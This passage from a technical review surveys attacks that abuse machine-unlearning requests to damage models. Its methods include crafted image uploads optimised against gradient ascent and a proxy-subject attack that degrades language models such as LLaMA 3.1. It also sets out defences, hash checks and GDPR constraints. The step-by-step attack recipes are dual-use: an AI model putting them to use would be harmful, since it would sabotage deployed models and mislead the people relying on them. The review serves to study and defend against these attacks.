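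### Why rescoring helps a requester who already knows everything

The adaptive Shapley requester lowered accuracy by 19 points more than the ordinary one. This does not contradict the proof that a fully informed requester gains nothing from being adaptive, because the proof concerns the best possible requester, and a Shapley ranking can be far from the best.

Cianfarani and Cohen show this for the memorising learner with a training set of three samples. Group A is a third of the population and has one sample, while group B is the rest and has two. Deleting the A sample raises the error by 1/6, and deleting both B samples raises it by 1/3. All three samples have a Shapley value of 1/6, because the two B samples share the credit for their group. A requester who uses Shapley values to choose one deletion must therefore pick at random, for an expected damage of 1/18, compared with 1/6 for the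 best choice, the A sample.

Rescoring after the first deletion can make the second more damaging. Without rescoring, the requester picks two of the three tied samples at random, and the expected damage is 4/18. With rescoring, a requester who first deletes one of the B samples will delete the other next, because it is now the only one in its group and its value has doubled to 1/3. This raises the expected damage to 5/18. The best plan is to delete both B samples from the start, which causes damage of 6/18 and needs no rescoring.

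Photographs probably behave in a similar way. Thousands of airplanes share the credit for teaching a classifier what an airplane looks like, so each one seems dispensable until most of the others have gone. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, work out the effect for linear regression. Suppose a training set contains c identical copies of a sample with leverage h, a number that measures how strongly a sample's own label pulls the model's prediction for it. Deleting all the copies has

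c · (1 − h) / (1 − c·h)

times the effect of deleting one. With four copies and a leverage of 0.2, that is 16 times the effect, where simple addition would predict four. The opposite can also happen. Two samples that each shift a prediction when deleted alone may partly cancel when deleted together.

A ranking made once misses both effects. The same paper proves that rescoring after each deletion solves the cancellation problem for pairs of samples, under certain conditions, but not the problem of copies, because the method starts with the single most influential sample and cannot undo that choice. Rescoring beat the one-time ranking throughout experiments on regression, classification and a small neural network. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) reports that step-by-step selection usually came close to the true optimum on a range of standard datasets, though often with a different set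 of samples. That work covers simple statistical estimates for which the optimum can be computed. Nobody has such a benchmark for deep networks, and 62.7 percent may be well short of the worst that 9,000 deletions could do.

The adaptive requester in the CIFAR-10 test also doesn't really need to watch the server. Someone with the whole training set can delete a batch from their own copy, train their own model, rescore, and then submit all 9,000 deletions in one request. The advantage comes from knowing the data and doing more computation.

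### Ten genuine images against an approximate update

A much smaller request can do harm if the server uses a cruder method than retraining. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine images from the CIFAR-10 training data and unlearned each set by gradient ascent. A normal set left the model with an error of 3.8 percent on the retained images, while the worst left it with 30.9 percent. Their altered requests did far more damage, but all ten images in the worst set would pass a hash check because they are genuine. A more deliberate search than random draws could well find a more harmful set.

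Under gradient ascent, larger forget sets were safer, probably because the method follows the average gradient of the forget set, which a few unusual images can dominate in a set of ten but not in a set of a hundred. Under exact unlearning, Huang and colleagues found in 500 draws for each size that the risk rose slightly as the forget set grew, because the new model had less data to learn from.

Jasiorski and colleagues found a similar contrast with 25 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, fewer than one in a thousand of the training images. In one test, all 25 showed the same digit. In another, the team picked the 25 with the "worst" model outputs, apparently those the model handled least well. They deleted the images by retraining and by two approximate methods. The influence method resembles the second-order update of Warnecke and colleagues, and the Fisher method adds noise to each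 parameter according to how sensitive the predictions are to it. The model scored 99.0 percent before the deletions.

| Method | After deleting 25 images of one digit | After deleting the 25 "worst" images |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Influence | 90.2% | 11.7% |
| Fisher | 84.4% | 78.2% |

The collapse to 11.7 percent is from one representative run, and results with the influence method varied widely across five runs. Bad settings may explain part of the collapse. In a separate test, the team used the Fisher method to delete a random 5 percent of the data, and the same kind of model fell to about 10 percent accuracy, which is no better than guessing. The Fisher method can therefore ruin a model without an attacker.

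The damage was partly reversible. After five passes of further training on the retained data plus similar replacement images, the model that had fallen to 11.7 percent recovered to 87.7 percent. With randomly chosen replacements it reached 92.7 percent, so choosing similar images, as "healing" does, gave no advantage in this test. A server without the retained data could not make this repair.

These results only partly rebut the sceptics' view, because finding a harmful set also takes knowledge. To pick the worst of 3,000 sets, an attacker needs to run the unlearning method 3,000 times on a copy of the model and measure the error on other people's data, or have good substitutes for all of these. Huang and colleagues also drew their sets from the entire training set, while the contributor with 400 airplanes could try many combinations of ten, but only of airplanes.

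An attacker can search for harmful deletions more efficiently than by drawing them at random. The survey *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) describes an earlier attack that represents each possible deletion as an on-off variable, then replaces these variables with continuous values so the attacker can follow a gradient towards the most harmful request. A second version spreads the requests over time to make them harder to notice.

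### Deleting one subject to damage another

The Proxy Unlearning Attack of Li, Zhu and colleagues applies when deletion requests to a language model name subjects instead of supplying samples. It targets a subject that the provider would probably refuse to delete, such as a well-known company or a demographic group. The attacker requests the deletion of other subjects, the proxies, that overlap with the target inside the model.

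The attack is based on the idea that a network has to represent many more things than it has dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions. An update that erases one subject therefore also shifts any others that overlap with it. To find these, the attacker puts the names of the target and of many permitted subjects into the same set of sentences and records the model's internal activations at each layer. The attacker rescales the activations so that patterns common to all subjects do not dominate, then compares the target with each candidate by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. A candidate counts as overlapping with the target in a layer if their similarity there is at least 0.9. The attacker discards candidates that overlap in only one or two layers, which may be chance, and those that overlap in very many, because deleting them would damage the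 model generally. The attacker then requests deletion of the most similar remaining candidates.

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), with gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation as the unlearning methods. The targets came from collections of general facts, medical terms and descriptions of social groups. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On average, the attack lowered the score on targets by 0.331 and the score on unrelated subjects by 0.082. Requests to delete the same number of randomly chosen subjects lowered these scores by 0.052 and 0.027.

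After the attack, one model answered a question about Nintendo by repeating the word "known", and another answer described death as a 2008 video game. Many of the wrong answers were fluent, so the damage is easy to miss.

Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with random requests matched the number of subjects but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, so stronger forgetting could explain some of the difference. The measure of overlap also depends on how the names are presented. In a sample of 30 pairs of targets and proxies, the similarity was almost exactly 1 for the bare names, in the layers selected for their high similarity. When the names appeared in questions, it was only 0.26, compared with about 0.13 for unrelated subjects. The overlap test picks harmful requests well, but shared storage may not fully explain why.

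Unlike the Shapley requester, this attacker does not need the training data and can work without the model's parameters. When the team chose proxies on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and submitted them to the 7-billion-parameter one, the target's score fell by 0.09 to 0.17. With a larger Qwen model as the substitute, it fell by 0.15 to 0.29, close to the 0.15 to 0.36 achieved with direct access. Short requests also worked on LLaMA, where a single proxy for each social-group target lowered the score by 0.117 and sixteen lowered it by 0.417.

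The attacker does need permission to delete a great many things. Li, Zhu and colleagues let the attacker choose among 10,000 to 100,000 subjects in Wikidata, a public database of people, places, works and concepts. With 10,000 subjects, the attacker found proxies for 63 of the social-group targets and 273 of the medical ones. With 100,000, the attacker found proxies for 86 and 1,069. None of these subjects has to be the requester's own data. This assumption may suit a service that accepts corrections or copyright complaints about any subject, but it does not suit one that lets people withdraw only information about themselves. There, the attacker would have a single candidate, which would have to overlap with the target by luck. Honest users could still cause the same damage by accident if the subjects they remove overlap with something important.

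The provider cannot avoid the problem by unlearning more gently. In a test on social groups with gradient ascent, one pass lowered the target's score by 0.066 and the proxies' score by 0.033, while eight passes lowered them by 0.855 and 0.800. Every setting that left the target intact also failed to remove the subjects in the request. The experiments did not include retraining. The attack should be much weaker against a model retrained without the texts about the proxies, because that model would still learn from the texts about Nintendo. However, few providers could afford to retrain a large language model for a deletion request.

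### Protecting subjects that nobody asked to delete

Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a defence that adds steps before and after unlearning without changing the unlearning method. The provider keeps a list of protected subjects. When a request arrives, the provider runs the same overlap test as the attacker to see which protected subjects are at risk. After the deletion, it retrains the model to answer questions about those subjects, while continuing gradient ascent on the subjects requested for deletion and pushing the model's internal representations of the two groups apart.

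Restoring the target could also restore the proxies, for the same reason that deleting the proxies damaged the target. The provider therefore removes from each repair step the part that would bring the proxies back:

g′ = g_V − max( 0, ⟨g_V, g_U⟩ / ‖g_U‖² ) · g_U

Here g_V is the gradient of the loss on the subjects to restore, and g_U is the gradient of the loss on the requested ones. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The formula subtracts something only when the inner product is positive.

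The table gives average scores over the three collections and both unlearning methods.

| Model and subjects | Before | After the attack | After the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, target | 0.841 | 0.421 | 0.778 |
| LLaMA, requested | 0.809 | 0.401 | 0.562 |
| LLaMA, unrelated | 0.749 | 0.652 | 0.654 |
| Qwen, target | 0.888 | 0.647 | 0.805 |
| Qwen, requested | 0.824 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
| Qwen, unrelated | 0.731 | 0.663 | 0.684 |

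The defence restored most of the lost knowledge about the targets. On Qwen it restored little knowledge of the requested subjects, but the deletion had not removed much of that knowledge and had damaged the targets more. On LLaMA the defence restored more of what the requester wanted deleted. In the worst case, with general facts and negative preference optimisation, the deletion had lowered the score on the requested subjects from 0.830 to 0.294, and the defence raised it to 0.585, undoing more than half of the deletion.

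The provider also has to guess in advance what needs protection. In the tests, the protected list always included the targets because it was the entire collection they came from. A provider could instead question the model after each deletion and repair whatever it now gets wrong. But asking one question about each subject failed to flag 25 to 35 percent of the targets that the overlap test had marked as vulnerable. Some of those targets may have been unharmed, since overlap only predicts damage. *PreUnlearn* (2026) studies the wider problem of predicting, before unlearning, which other knowledge a deletion will damage.

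Repairs guided by such questioning restored more of the target's score than the full defence did on two of the three collections, but they also brought back more of what the requester had asked the provider to delete. On general facts, the score on the requested subjects recovered to 0.745, close to the 0.830 it had before the request.

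## How much the attacker must know about the model and the unlearning method

Cianfarani and Cohen's most damaging requester had the whole training set, while the attacker that Hu and colleagues describe saw no more of the model than any other customer. Both attacks depend on how well the attacker can predict the effect of a deletion. Huang and colleagues built an attack around that prediction, in which the attacker contributes photographs, calculates how the server's unlearning step will respond to altered versions, and uses the results to design the versions it uploads for deletion.

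### Designing a request around the unlearning step

The attacker looks for altered images X′ that solve

maximise over X′:  L_R( U(θ, X′) )

Here θ stands for the model's current parameters, U(θ, X′) for the parameters after the server unlearns X′, and L_R for the average loss on the retain set. The images keep their original labels.

The server uses gradient ascent, and for requests of fewer than 128 images it takes only one step. The unlearned parameters are therefore θ′ = θ + η · g(X′), where g is the gradient of the loss on the uploaded images and η is the step size. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how any pixel x′ affects the final loss:

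∂L_R/∂x′ = η · (∂g/∂x′)ᵀ · ∇L_R(θ′)

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on retained images fastest. The factor ∂g/∂x′ measures how changing a pixel alters the server's step. The attacker can combine the two to adjust the pixels until the server's step moves the model in the harmful direction. After each adjustment, the attacker recalculates θ′ and repeats the process. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 repetitions took about 72 seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor.

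The CIFAR-10 model came from a public unlearning competition in 2023. Huang and colleagues chose the unlearning settings so that honest requests worked well. After these requests, the model's accuracy was 83 to 89 percent on the forgotten images, about the same as on new images, and 98 to 99 percent on the retained images.

In one example with 20 images, the model's accuracy on the retained images was 99.44 percent after the server unlearned the originals and 4.32 percent after it unlearned altered versions that looked almost the same. The table gives the mean loss of accuracy on retained CIFAR-10 images over five sets of images, in percentage points, with the largest loss in parentheses. The last two columns are for attackers who don't have the model's parameters.

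| Images in the request | White-box | Black-box with trial deletions | Designed on a substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 (93.7) | 39.0 (42.1) | 48.4 (68.0) |
| 20 | 93.2 (95.1) | 27.0 (35.0) | 29.4 (37.4) |
| 50 | 91.9 (94.4) | 15.6 (20.3) | 11.6 (14.2) |
| 100 | 92.4 (95.5) | 11.9 (15.3) | 3.6 (3.9) |

With white-box access, ten images did nearly as much damage as a hundred. But on ImageNet, the attack was unreliable with ten images, causing a mean loss of 32 points and a maximum of 71. With 50 or more images, the mean loss was about 95 points.

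The attacker can also target one class by maximising the loss on images of that class alone. Huang and colleagues did this while keeping the drop in accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes below ten points. With ten uploads, accuracy fell by 87 points on airplanes and by 25 on automobiles. Hu and colleagues needed 400 uploads to lower accuracy on airplanes by 52 points compared with an honest deletion. They used a different model and unlearning rule, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing the parameters, but the difference in the number of images is very large.

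### Why the direction matters

Huang and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier that makes the effect of the attacker's knowledge easy to see. Its weights, h, are the sum of y·x over all training samples, where each sample x is a random vector of length about 1 and its label y is +1 or −1. The classifier predicts a new sample's label by taking the sign of the sample's inner product with h. The server unlearns by subtracting y·x from h for every sample in the request. If the request is honest, this unlearning is exact, because the remaining weights, h_R, are the sum of y·x over the retained samples.

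Suppose that the attacker shifts each of m samples a distance ε in a chosen direction u, so that x′ = x + ε·y·u. Because y² = 1, the server subtracts an extra ε·u for each sample and ends up with

h_R − m·ε·u

Huang and colleagues prove that small shifts of this kind can make the model misclassify every retained sample, and that the number of samples needed grows only with the square root of the training set's size. The attacker can do this by choosing u to point in the same direction as h_R. With 10,000 retained samples in a very high-dimensional space, h_R has a length of about 100. If each shift is a tenth of a sample's length, 2,000 altered samples subtract a total of 200 units in that direction. This leaves −h_R, which misclassifies every sample that h_R classified correctly.

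In this model the attacker doesn't need anyone else's data. They can read h from the parameters, subtract their own samples, and get h_R. Without the parameters they would have to guess the direction, and a random guess would be almost perpendicular to h_R and have almost no effect. A partly correct guess would do part of the damage. If its cosine with the true direction were 0.5, the attacker would need about twice as many samples to do the full damage.

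For a deep network, the parameters alone do not give the gradient on the retained images, so the white-box attacker also needs those images or a good substitute for them.

### What "black-box" means here

Hu and colleagues' black-box attacker can only query the running model. Huang and colleagues use the same term for an attacker who can submit a deletion request, let the unlearning method run, and read the resulting loss on the retained images. This attacker then starts again from the original model with a slightly different request.

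Write G(X′) for the loss that follows the deletion of X′. At each step, the attacker draws a random change Δ to the images and tries it in both directions:

estimated gradient = ½ · [ G(X′ + Δ) − G(X′ − Δ) ] · Δ

If adding Δ to the images does more damage than subtracting it, the attacker moves the images in the direction of Δ. Otherwise, the attacker moves them in the opposite direction. A run of 1,000 steps takes at least 2,000 trial deletions. The ImageNet version averages five random directions at each step, so it takes about 10,000. Huang and colleagues also searched for the attack settings that worked best, which takes more trials.

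An ordinary contributor cannot run thousands of trial deletions from the same starting model. Someone who deletes 400 photographs ten at a time sees only 40 results, and each deletion changes the model before the next. The contributor also lacks the retained images, but this is a smaller obstacle because they could estimate the loss by querying the updated model with their own labelled pictures. Anyone who can run that many trials probably has a copy of the model, which would let them use the stronger white-box attack. A server could accidentally provide some of this feedback if it rolled back each harmful request, told the user, and let them try again.

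The paper gives conflicting figures for how well the attack works on CIFAR-10. The abstract of the ICLR version gives a test accuracy of 8.5 percent after the black-box attack, and the text mentions a loss of up to 89.6 points on retained images. In the detailed results, however, the largest loss is 42.1 points on retained images and 38.0 on new ones. The model scored about 88 percent on new images after an honest request, so a 38-point loss would leave it at about 50 percent, not 8.5. The conflict is unresolved, and the table above uses the detailed results, which cover every request size.

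On ImageNet, requests to delete ten images caused a mean loss of 69 points with black-box access and 32 points with white-box access. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box search evidently missed much better solutions for small requests, and its average understates the risk.

Huang and colleagues attribute the black-box attack's weaker results on larger requests to the number of values the attacker must adjust. Ten CIFAR-10 images have 30,720 colour values and a hundred have 307,200. The more values there are, the less the attacker learns about each one from a random change.

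The attacker does not need to have contributed any of the training data. When Huang and colleagues started the black-box search from random pixels, ten images lowered retained accuracy by 67 points. Pictures from CIFAR-100, which the model had never seen, lowered it by 31. Random pixels did more damage than real training images, which lowered it by at most 42 points. This suggests that gradient ascent on a few very unusual images is dangerous in itself. A test with unoptimised random pixels would show how much the search adds. Huang and colleagues expect that a server that screened its requests would catch uploads like these.

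### Designing the request on a substitute model

A more realistic attacker trains a substitute model, uses it to design the deletion request, and submits the request once. The attacker needs neither the real model's parameters nor trial deletions. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, ran the white-box attack on it, and sent the resulting images to the competition model, whose training details they did not know.

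The mean loss was 48 points with ten images, more than the black-box attack achieved with thousands of trials, but under four points with a hundred. The two models have different parameters, so a request tuned closely to one will lose some of its effect on the other, but this does not explain why larger requests transfer so much worse. The average gradient of ten images may be easier to push to an extreme that harms any similar model, while damage with a hundred may depend on many small adjustments that work only on the substitute. Huang and colleagues do not test any explanation.

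The attacker can choose the size of the request, so a contributor with 400 photographs would ask to delete only ten. They could not be sure of the result, because the losses from different sets of ten varied with a standard deviation of 13 points. But they could test several sets on a second substitute model and submit the one that worked best on both substitutes. A server might weaken such a request by waiting until it had a hundred deletions and processing them together, so the attacker's ten images made up only a tenth of the average gradient, but it would then take longer to comply with honest requests.

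This test still favors the attacker because the substitute was trained on CIFAR-10, the same dataset as the target, and few contributors would have the company's training photographs. They could instead collect public pictures of the same ten classes and label them with the service's predictions, but the backdoor attack of Liu, Wang and colleagues became much less reliable when the substitute was trained this way.

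### Whether the attacker must know the unlearning method

Requests that Huang and colleagues designed for one version of gradient ascent also worked against others. They tested plain gradient ascent, a version with a penalty for any rise in the loss on the retain set, and a version with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. With 20 images and white-box access, the largest accuracy drop over five sets was between 91 and 95 points for all nine combinations of the version the attacker designed for and the version the server used.

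This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods contain the same gradient-ascent step. With requests this small, the server takes only one step, starting from the original model, so the penalty for moving away from that model has a gradient of zero. The penalty on retained loss probably contributes little either, since the model already classifies about 99 percent of the retained images correctly. All three servers may therefore have made almost the same update. Attacks designed directly for the two penalised methods also succeeded, with losses of 89 to 94 points on CIFAR-10, which fits this reading.

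Unlearning methods outside this family can respond very differently. Hu and colleagues, for example, found that random relabelling weakened their attack. Their attacker could make the altered images without knowing the unlearning method, but could not predict whether the images would work.

Attacks that use genuine deletions may carry over between unlearning methods more easily than attacks that use altered uploads. Every method is supposed to approximate a model retrained without the forget set, so deletions that harm the retrained model should do some harm under any method that approximates it well. The effect of an altered upload depends instead on what a particular method's formula does with false input. The trigger of Liu, Wang and colleagues mostly still worked when the attacker guessed the wrong method, and a later attack on a model's confidence, described below, gives broader evidence.

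### Earlier and later attacks that start from the parameters

Much of the other research on malicious requests also begins with an attacker who can read the parameters. Zhao, Qian and colleagues, in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (2023), choose which genuine samples to delete. Each possible deletion has a variable ω between 0 and 1, and the attacker multiplies the sample's contribution to the update by

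s(ω) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −φ · (2ω − 1) ) )

The constant φ sets how sharply the curve rises around ω = 0.5. With φ = 10, a sample with ω = 0.9 counts almost fully and one with ω = 0.1 hardly counts. At the end, the attacker deletes the samples whose ω is at least 0.5.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues work through an example that uses the second-order update of Warnecke and colleagues, so the attacker needs both the model's parameters and the inverse Hessian. A contributor could not calculate the inverse Hessian from their own photographs. Zhao, Qian and colleagues also consider a black-box setting, in which the attacker has no prior knowledge of the model.

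In the sequential version, requests arrive one at a time. At each step, the attacker sees the current parameters and the next request, and must immediately decide whether to tamper with that request. The attacker can, for example, turn a deletion into a modification, so that the server replaces the sample with an altered one instead of removing it. The attacker aims to keep the model close to a chosen target, measured at each step by the distance between the two sets of parameters.

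Zhao, Qian and colleagues call this setting "very restricted" because the attacker owns no training data. But the attacker reads the parameters after every update and rewrites requests in transit. Such an attacker is an insider or someone who has broken into the request channel, not a contributor using the service as intended.

An attacker can do some harm without knowing anything about the model. In a demonstration on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, Zhao, Qian and colleagues deleted random records of white defendants, the smaller group in their data. This widened the gap between the two racial groups on two standard measures of fairness. The attacker only had to know which group each record belonged to, but the demonstration removed up to half of the group's records, far more than one person could withdraw.

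The same paper also proves a limit on what any choice of genuine deletions can do in simple models. If the loss is strongly convex with constant M, and changes by at most L times the distance when the parameters move, then retraining without the forget set moves the best parameters by no more than

2·L·|D_f| / (M·N)

where |D_f| is the size of the forget set and N that of the training set. If 400 of 40,000 samples go, the limit is 0.02·L/M, whether the attacker picks them at random or with complete knowledge. The proof does not cover deep networks, and it compares retrained models, so it sets no limit on the damage from an approximate update or an altered upload.

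### Changing the model's confidence instead of its answers

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, choose deletions that make a model too confident or not confident enough about certain inputs without changing its predicted labels. They contrast this with earlier attacks, including their own group's 2023 attack, that were designed mainly to cause wrong labels. In a hospital, a classifier might still name the right skin disease but with so little confidence that a doctor disregards the diagnosis.

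To lower the model's confidence in its prediction, the attacker tries to shrink the gap between the probabilities of the predicted label and the runner-up. The attacker calculates the parameter change that would do this, then looks for deletions that would move the parameters in the same direction. A second term in the objective makes the target's probabilities resemble those of ordinary images with many close neighbours, so that the result looks natural.

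They measured the effect with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and first-order unlearning, a combined attack that caused both kinds of error raised the calibration error from 0.100 to 0.338, while random deletions left it at 0.100. The attack also raised the calibration error for five other ways of estimating confidence, though for one of them on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it rose only from 0.157 to 0.190. A server that tested only accuracy after each deletion could easily miss the attack.

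The main tests are white-box, and the attacker picks from the training images most similar to each target. Few contributors would hold exactly those images. In the black-box case, the attacker trains surrogate models, designs the request on them, and then uses it against the target model. Qian and colleagues report that this worked on a model with a different architecture. Requests designed for the first-order method also raised the calibration error under five other methods, including Fisher forgetting, the second-order update and SISA, which retrains. These methods differ from one another far more than the three variants that Huang and colleagues compared.

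The attack in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2024) has a different aim. It uses a small number of malicious requests to make a model easier to fool with altered inputs later, especially if its developers had trained it to resist such inputs. In *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks required attackers to fix a target in advance, could not handle many attack requests efficiently, and gave unstable results because the loss of a neural network is not convex.

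### Requirements of the main attacks

In the table below, "feedback" means information from trial deletions or earlier updates to the model, but not from ordinary queries before the request. Where an attack has a weaker version that uses a substitute, the table lists both versions.

| Attack | Access to the model | Knowledge of the unlearning method | Other people's data | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
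| Hu and colleagues, pushing | Black-box, with many queries | None | None | None |
| Ren and colleagues, common words | None | None | None | None |
| Huang and colleagues, white-box | Parameters | Gradient-ascent family | Retained images | None |
| Huang and colleagues, black-box | Trial deletions | Assumed known | Loss on retained images | Thousands of trials |
| Huang and colleagues, substitute | None | Assumed known | Enough to train a substitute | None |
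| Ma and colleagues, condensed images | None | None | Training data or a related public dataset | None |
| Di and colleagues, hidden poison | Network design and gradients | None | Training set, if used to obtain gradients | None |
| UBA-Inf | Black-box, with a public substitute | None | Auxiliary data for the same task | None |
| ReVeil | None | None | None | None |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, no poison | Parameters, or a substitute | Assumed known, but a wrong guess can still work | None, but the attacker holds a large share | None |
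| Marchant and colleagues, slow-down | Type of model | Certified updates | Training set, or similar data | None |
| Cianfarani and Cohen, adaptive Shapley | Parameters | None | Whole training set | None, if the attacker retrains a copy |
| Li, Zhu and colleagues, proxy subjects | Parameters, or a related model | None | None | None |
| Zhao, Qian and colleagues, static | Parameters | Known | Hessian of the training loss | None |
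| Zhao, Qian and colleagues, sequential | Parameters after every update | Known | Other users' requests | Every updated model |
| Qian and colleagues, confidence | Parameters, or surrogates | Assumed known, but transfers to other methods | Training images similar to the target | None |

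## Whether the server lacks the training data and can recognise an altered sample

Hu and colleagues use altered images of airplanes, and Huang and colleagues use optimised images. Both attacks rely on the server unlearning whatever a user uploads. A server with the original photographs could refuse altered ones, or ignore them and unlearn the originals. Much of the danger therefore depends on who stores the training data and on whether a check can distinguish copies uploaded maliciously from those uploaded in good faith.

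### Why a server might not hold the data

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the server has no training data. First, contributors may not want a hosting company to store records that identify them. Second, many countries regulate how companies collect, store and use personal data, so a host may choose to hold none. As an example of the legal risk, they cite Meta, which was fined 1.2 billion euros in May 2023 and ordered to stop transferring European Facebook users' data to the United States.

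The first reason is hard to reconcile with the deletion procedure in the same paper, because a contributor who doesn't want the server to have their photographs must upload them in order to withdraw them. The second reason is about convenience. The Meta case concerned transfers between countries. It doesn't show that a host is forbidden to store a customer's training data, and many hosts do store it. Hu and colleagues mention that Lufthansa Technik uses Google Cloud AutoML, which trains models on data its customers upload.

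Some hosts will receive only a finished model, without its training data. They cannot retrain, so they have to use the approximate methods that altered uploads can exploit. They also cannot compare an upload with the original, so they don't know when someone has altered it. Either retraining or comparison would be enough to stop an altered upload. A server that retrains only has to work out which records to leave out, and it never calculates anything from the uploaded pixels.

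The model provider still has the training set in this setup. It could answer deletion requests itself, or give the server a table of hashes, as Ma and colleagues assume. Hu and colleagues object that retraining on the provider's own machines and then redeploying the model costs money and causes delay. This is a fair objection to retraining, but it does not apply to checking submitted samples against the hashes. A common type of hash is 32 bytes, so a table for all 40,000 photographs in the running example would be about 1.3 megabytes.

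The assumption is harder to dismiss if the provider has deleted the training set too. Hu and colleagues mention that some companies do this to comply with the law, and regulators encourage it. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The safeguards they list include deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible. A provider that follows this advice reduces the harm from a data leak but can no longer retrain without one person's records. It can still compute the hashes before it deletes the files, although a hash may itself count as personal data if someone can link it to a person.

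### What European law asks of the server

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the setup of Hu and colleagues, the model provider would probably be the controller of the training data and the server would be the processor. But Hu and colleagues also write that control of the model passes to the server, which might make the server a controller with its own duties. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) stresses that these roles depend on the facts of each case.

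Article 28 allows a processor to hold personal data under a contract and on the controller's instructions, and requires it to help the controller answer people's requests. European law therefore doesn't force a host to work without the training data, and a host that has none can pass a request on to the provider. There is usually time to do so, because Article 12 gives the controller a month to tell the person what it has done, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. Neither article requires a server to change its model automatically within minutes of an upload.

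The server can also refuse some deletion requests, although *Attack by Unlearning* describes them as legally mandated and impossible to deny. Article 17 of the GDPR gives a right to erasure only on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent, and with exceptions. The right covers only personal data about the person who asks, so the 400 photographs of airplanes might not qualify.

Two paragraphs of Article 12 deal with doubtful requests. Paragraph 6 lets a controller ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. This helps against an impostor but not against a real contributor who uploads altered files. Paragraph 5 lets a controller refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A request to unlearn pictures that the model never trained on ought to count as unfounded, but the controller has to prove that it is, which a server with no record of the training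 data could hardly do.

Under the law, the upload could also serve the narrower purpose of helping the controller find the user's record. The EDPB explains that a controller that doesn't need to identify people for its processing doesn't have to keep extra information just to answer their requests. It can decline most such requests unless the person supplies identifying information, which could be a photograph. The photograph only has to lead the controller to the right record, because the controller can unlearn its own copy.

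The rules on abuse may change. According to a summary of the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*, the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor support the European Commission's aim to clarify what controllers can do when people abuse their rights. Their reservation concerns people who use the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A deletion request designed to damage a model is a different problem, and the law still has no specific rule for it.

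### Whether anyone offers such a service

In the draft guidelines, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, the EDPB writes that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary on the guidelines, goes further. It argues that a company can only filter a trained model's output, whereas a search engine can remove a result for one person on request and in a way that the person can verify. This overstates the case, because a provider that still has its data can retrain the model. Retraining may be impractical, though, for a model that takes weeks to train on a thousand processors.

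In an earlier opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) listed measures that companies could adopt to protect people's rights. Before training, a company could wait after collecting the data so that people have time to object, or offer an unconditional opt-out. After training, it could filter the model's output or use techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data. According to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, a law firm's summary, the 2026 draft also mentions unlearning, alongside continuous monitoring of output, as a safeguard for sensitive data such as health records.

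Regulators can also order much cruder remedies. The EDPB says that if a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. When choosing a measure, the authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem and what is technically and financially feasible. A regulator issues such an order after an investigation, so a malicious contributor can't trigger one with an upload.

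None of this shows what companies do when an individual writes to them. The research papers cite commercial precedents, but no company in them edited a working model to remove one person's influence, and there seems to be no documented case of a company that does this routinely on request. Hu and colleagues point to Google Analytics 4, which lets its customers delete a user's data through an automated interface, but that data is in a database. Ma and colleagues note that Google Search received millions of requests in five years to remove web addresses from its results. The US Federal Trade Commission made Ever delete entire models.

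Researchers have a similar impression. In 2024, Huang and colleagues judged that their attack posed little immediate risk because companies had not yet widely deployed unlearning. In October 2026, Cianfarani and Cohen still called the methods "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments". There would be plenty of demand for a working service. In February 2026, the EDPB described erasure as one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights and a frequent subject of complaints.

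The substitutes for unlearning that companies could use today would change the threat. An output filter does not change the model's parameters, so an altered upload has no update to corrupt, though filtering a common name could block useful answers about other people. Leaving the withdrawn data out of the model's next version also makes altered uploads harmless, but it does not stop hidden poison. If the attacker withdraws the cover samples, the error will appear when the company releases that version.

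### Exact hashes

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. The server hashes each upload and looks for the result in the provider's table of hashes. An altered image of an airplane won't match, however closely it resembles the original, and the attacker has no practical way to make one that does.

An honest contributor's copy also fails an exact match if they have resized it, saved it again as a JPEG or sent it through a messaging app. JPEG discards some information even at its highest quality setting, so the contributor cannot recover the original file from the copy. They may have supplied the photograph years ago and no longer have the original. The legal right covers a person's data whether or not they kept a particular file, so a service that required exact matches would need another way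 to handle these people's requests.

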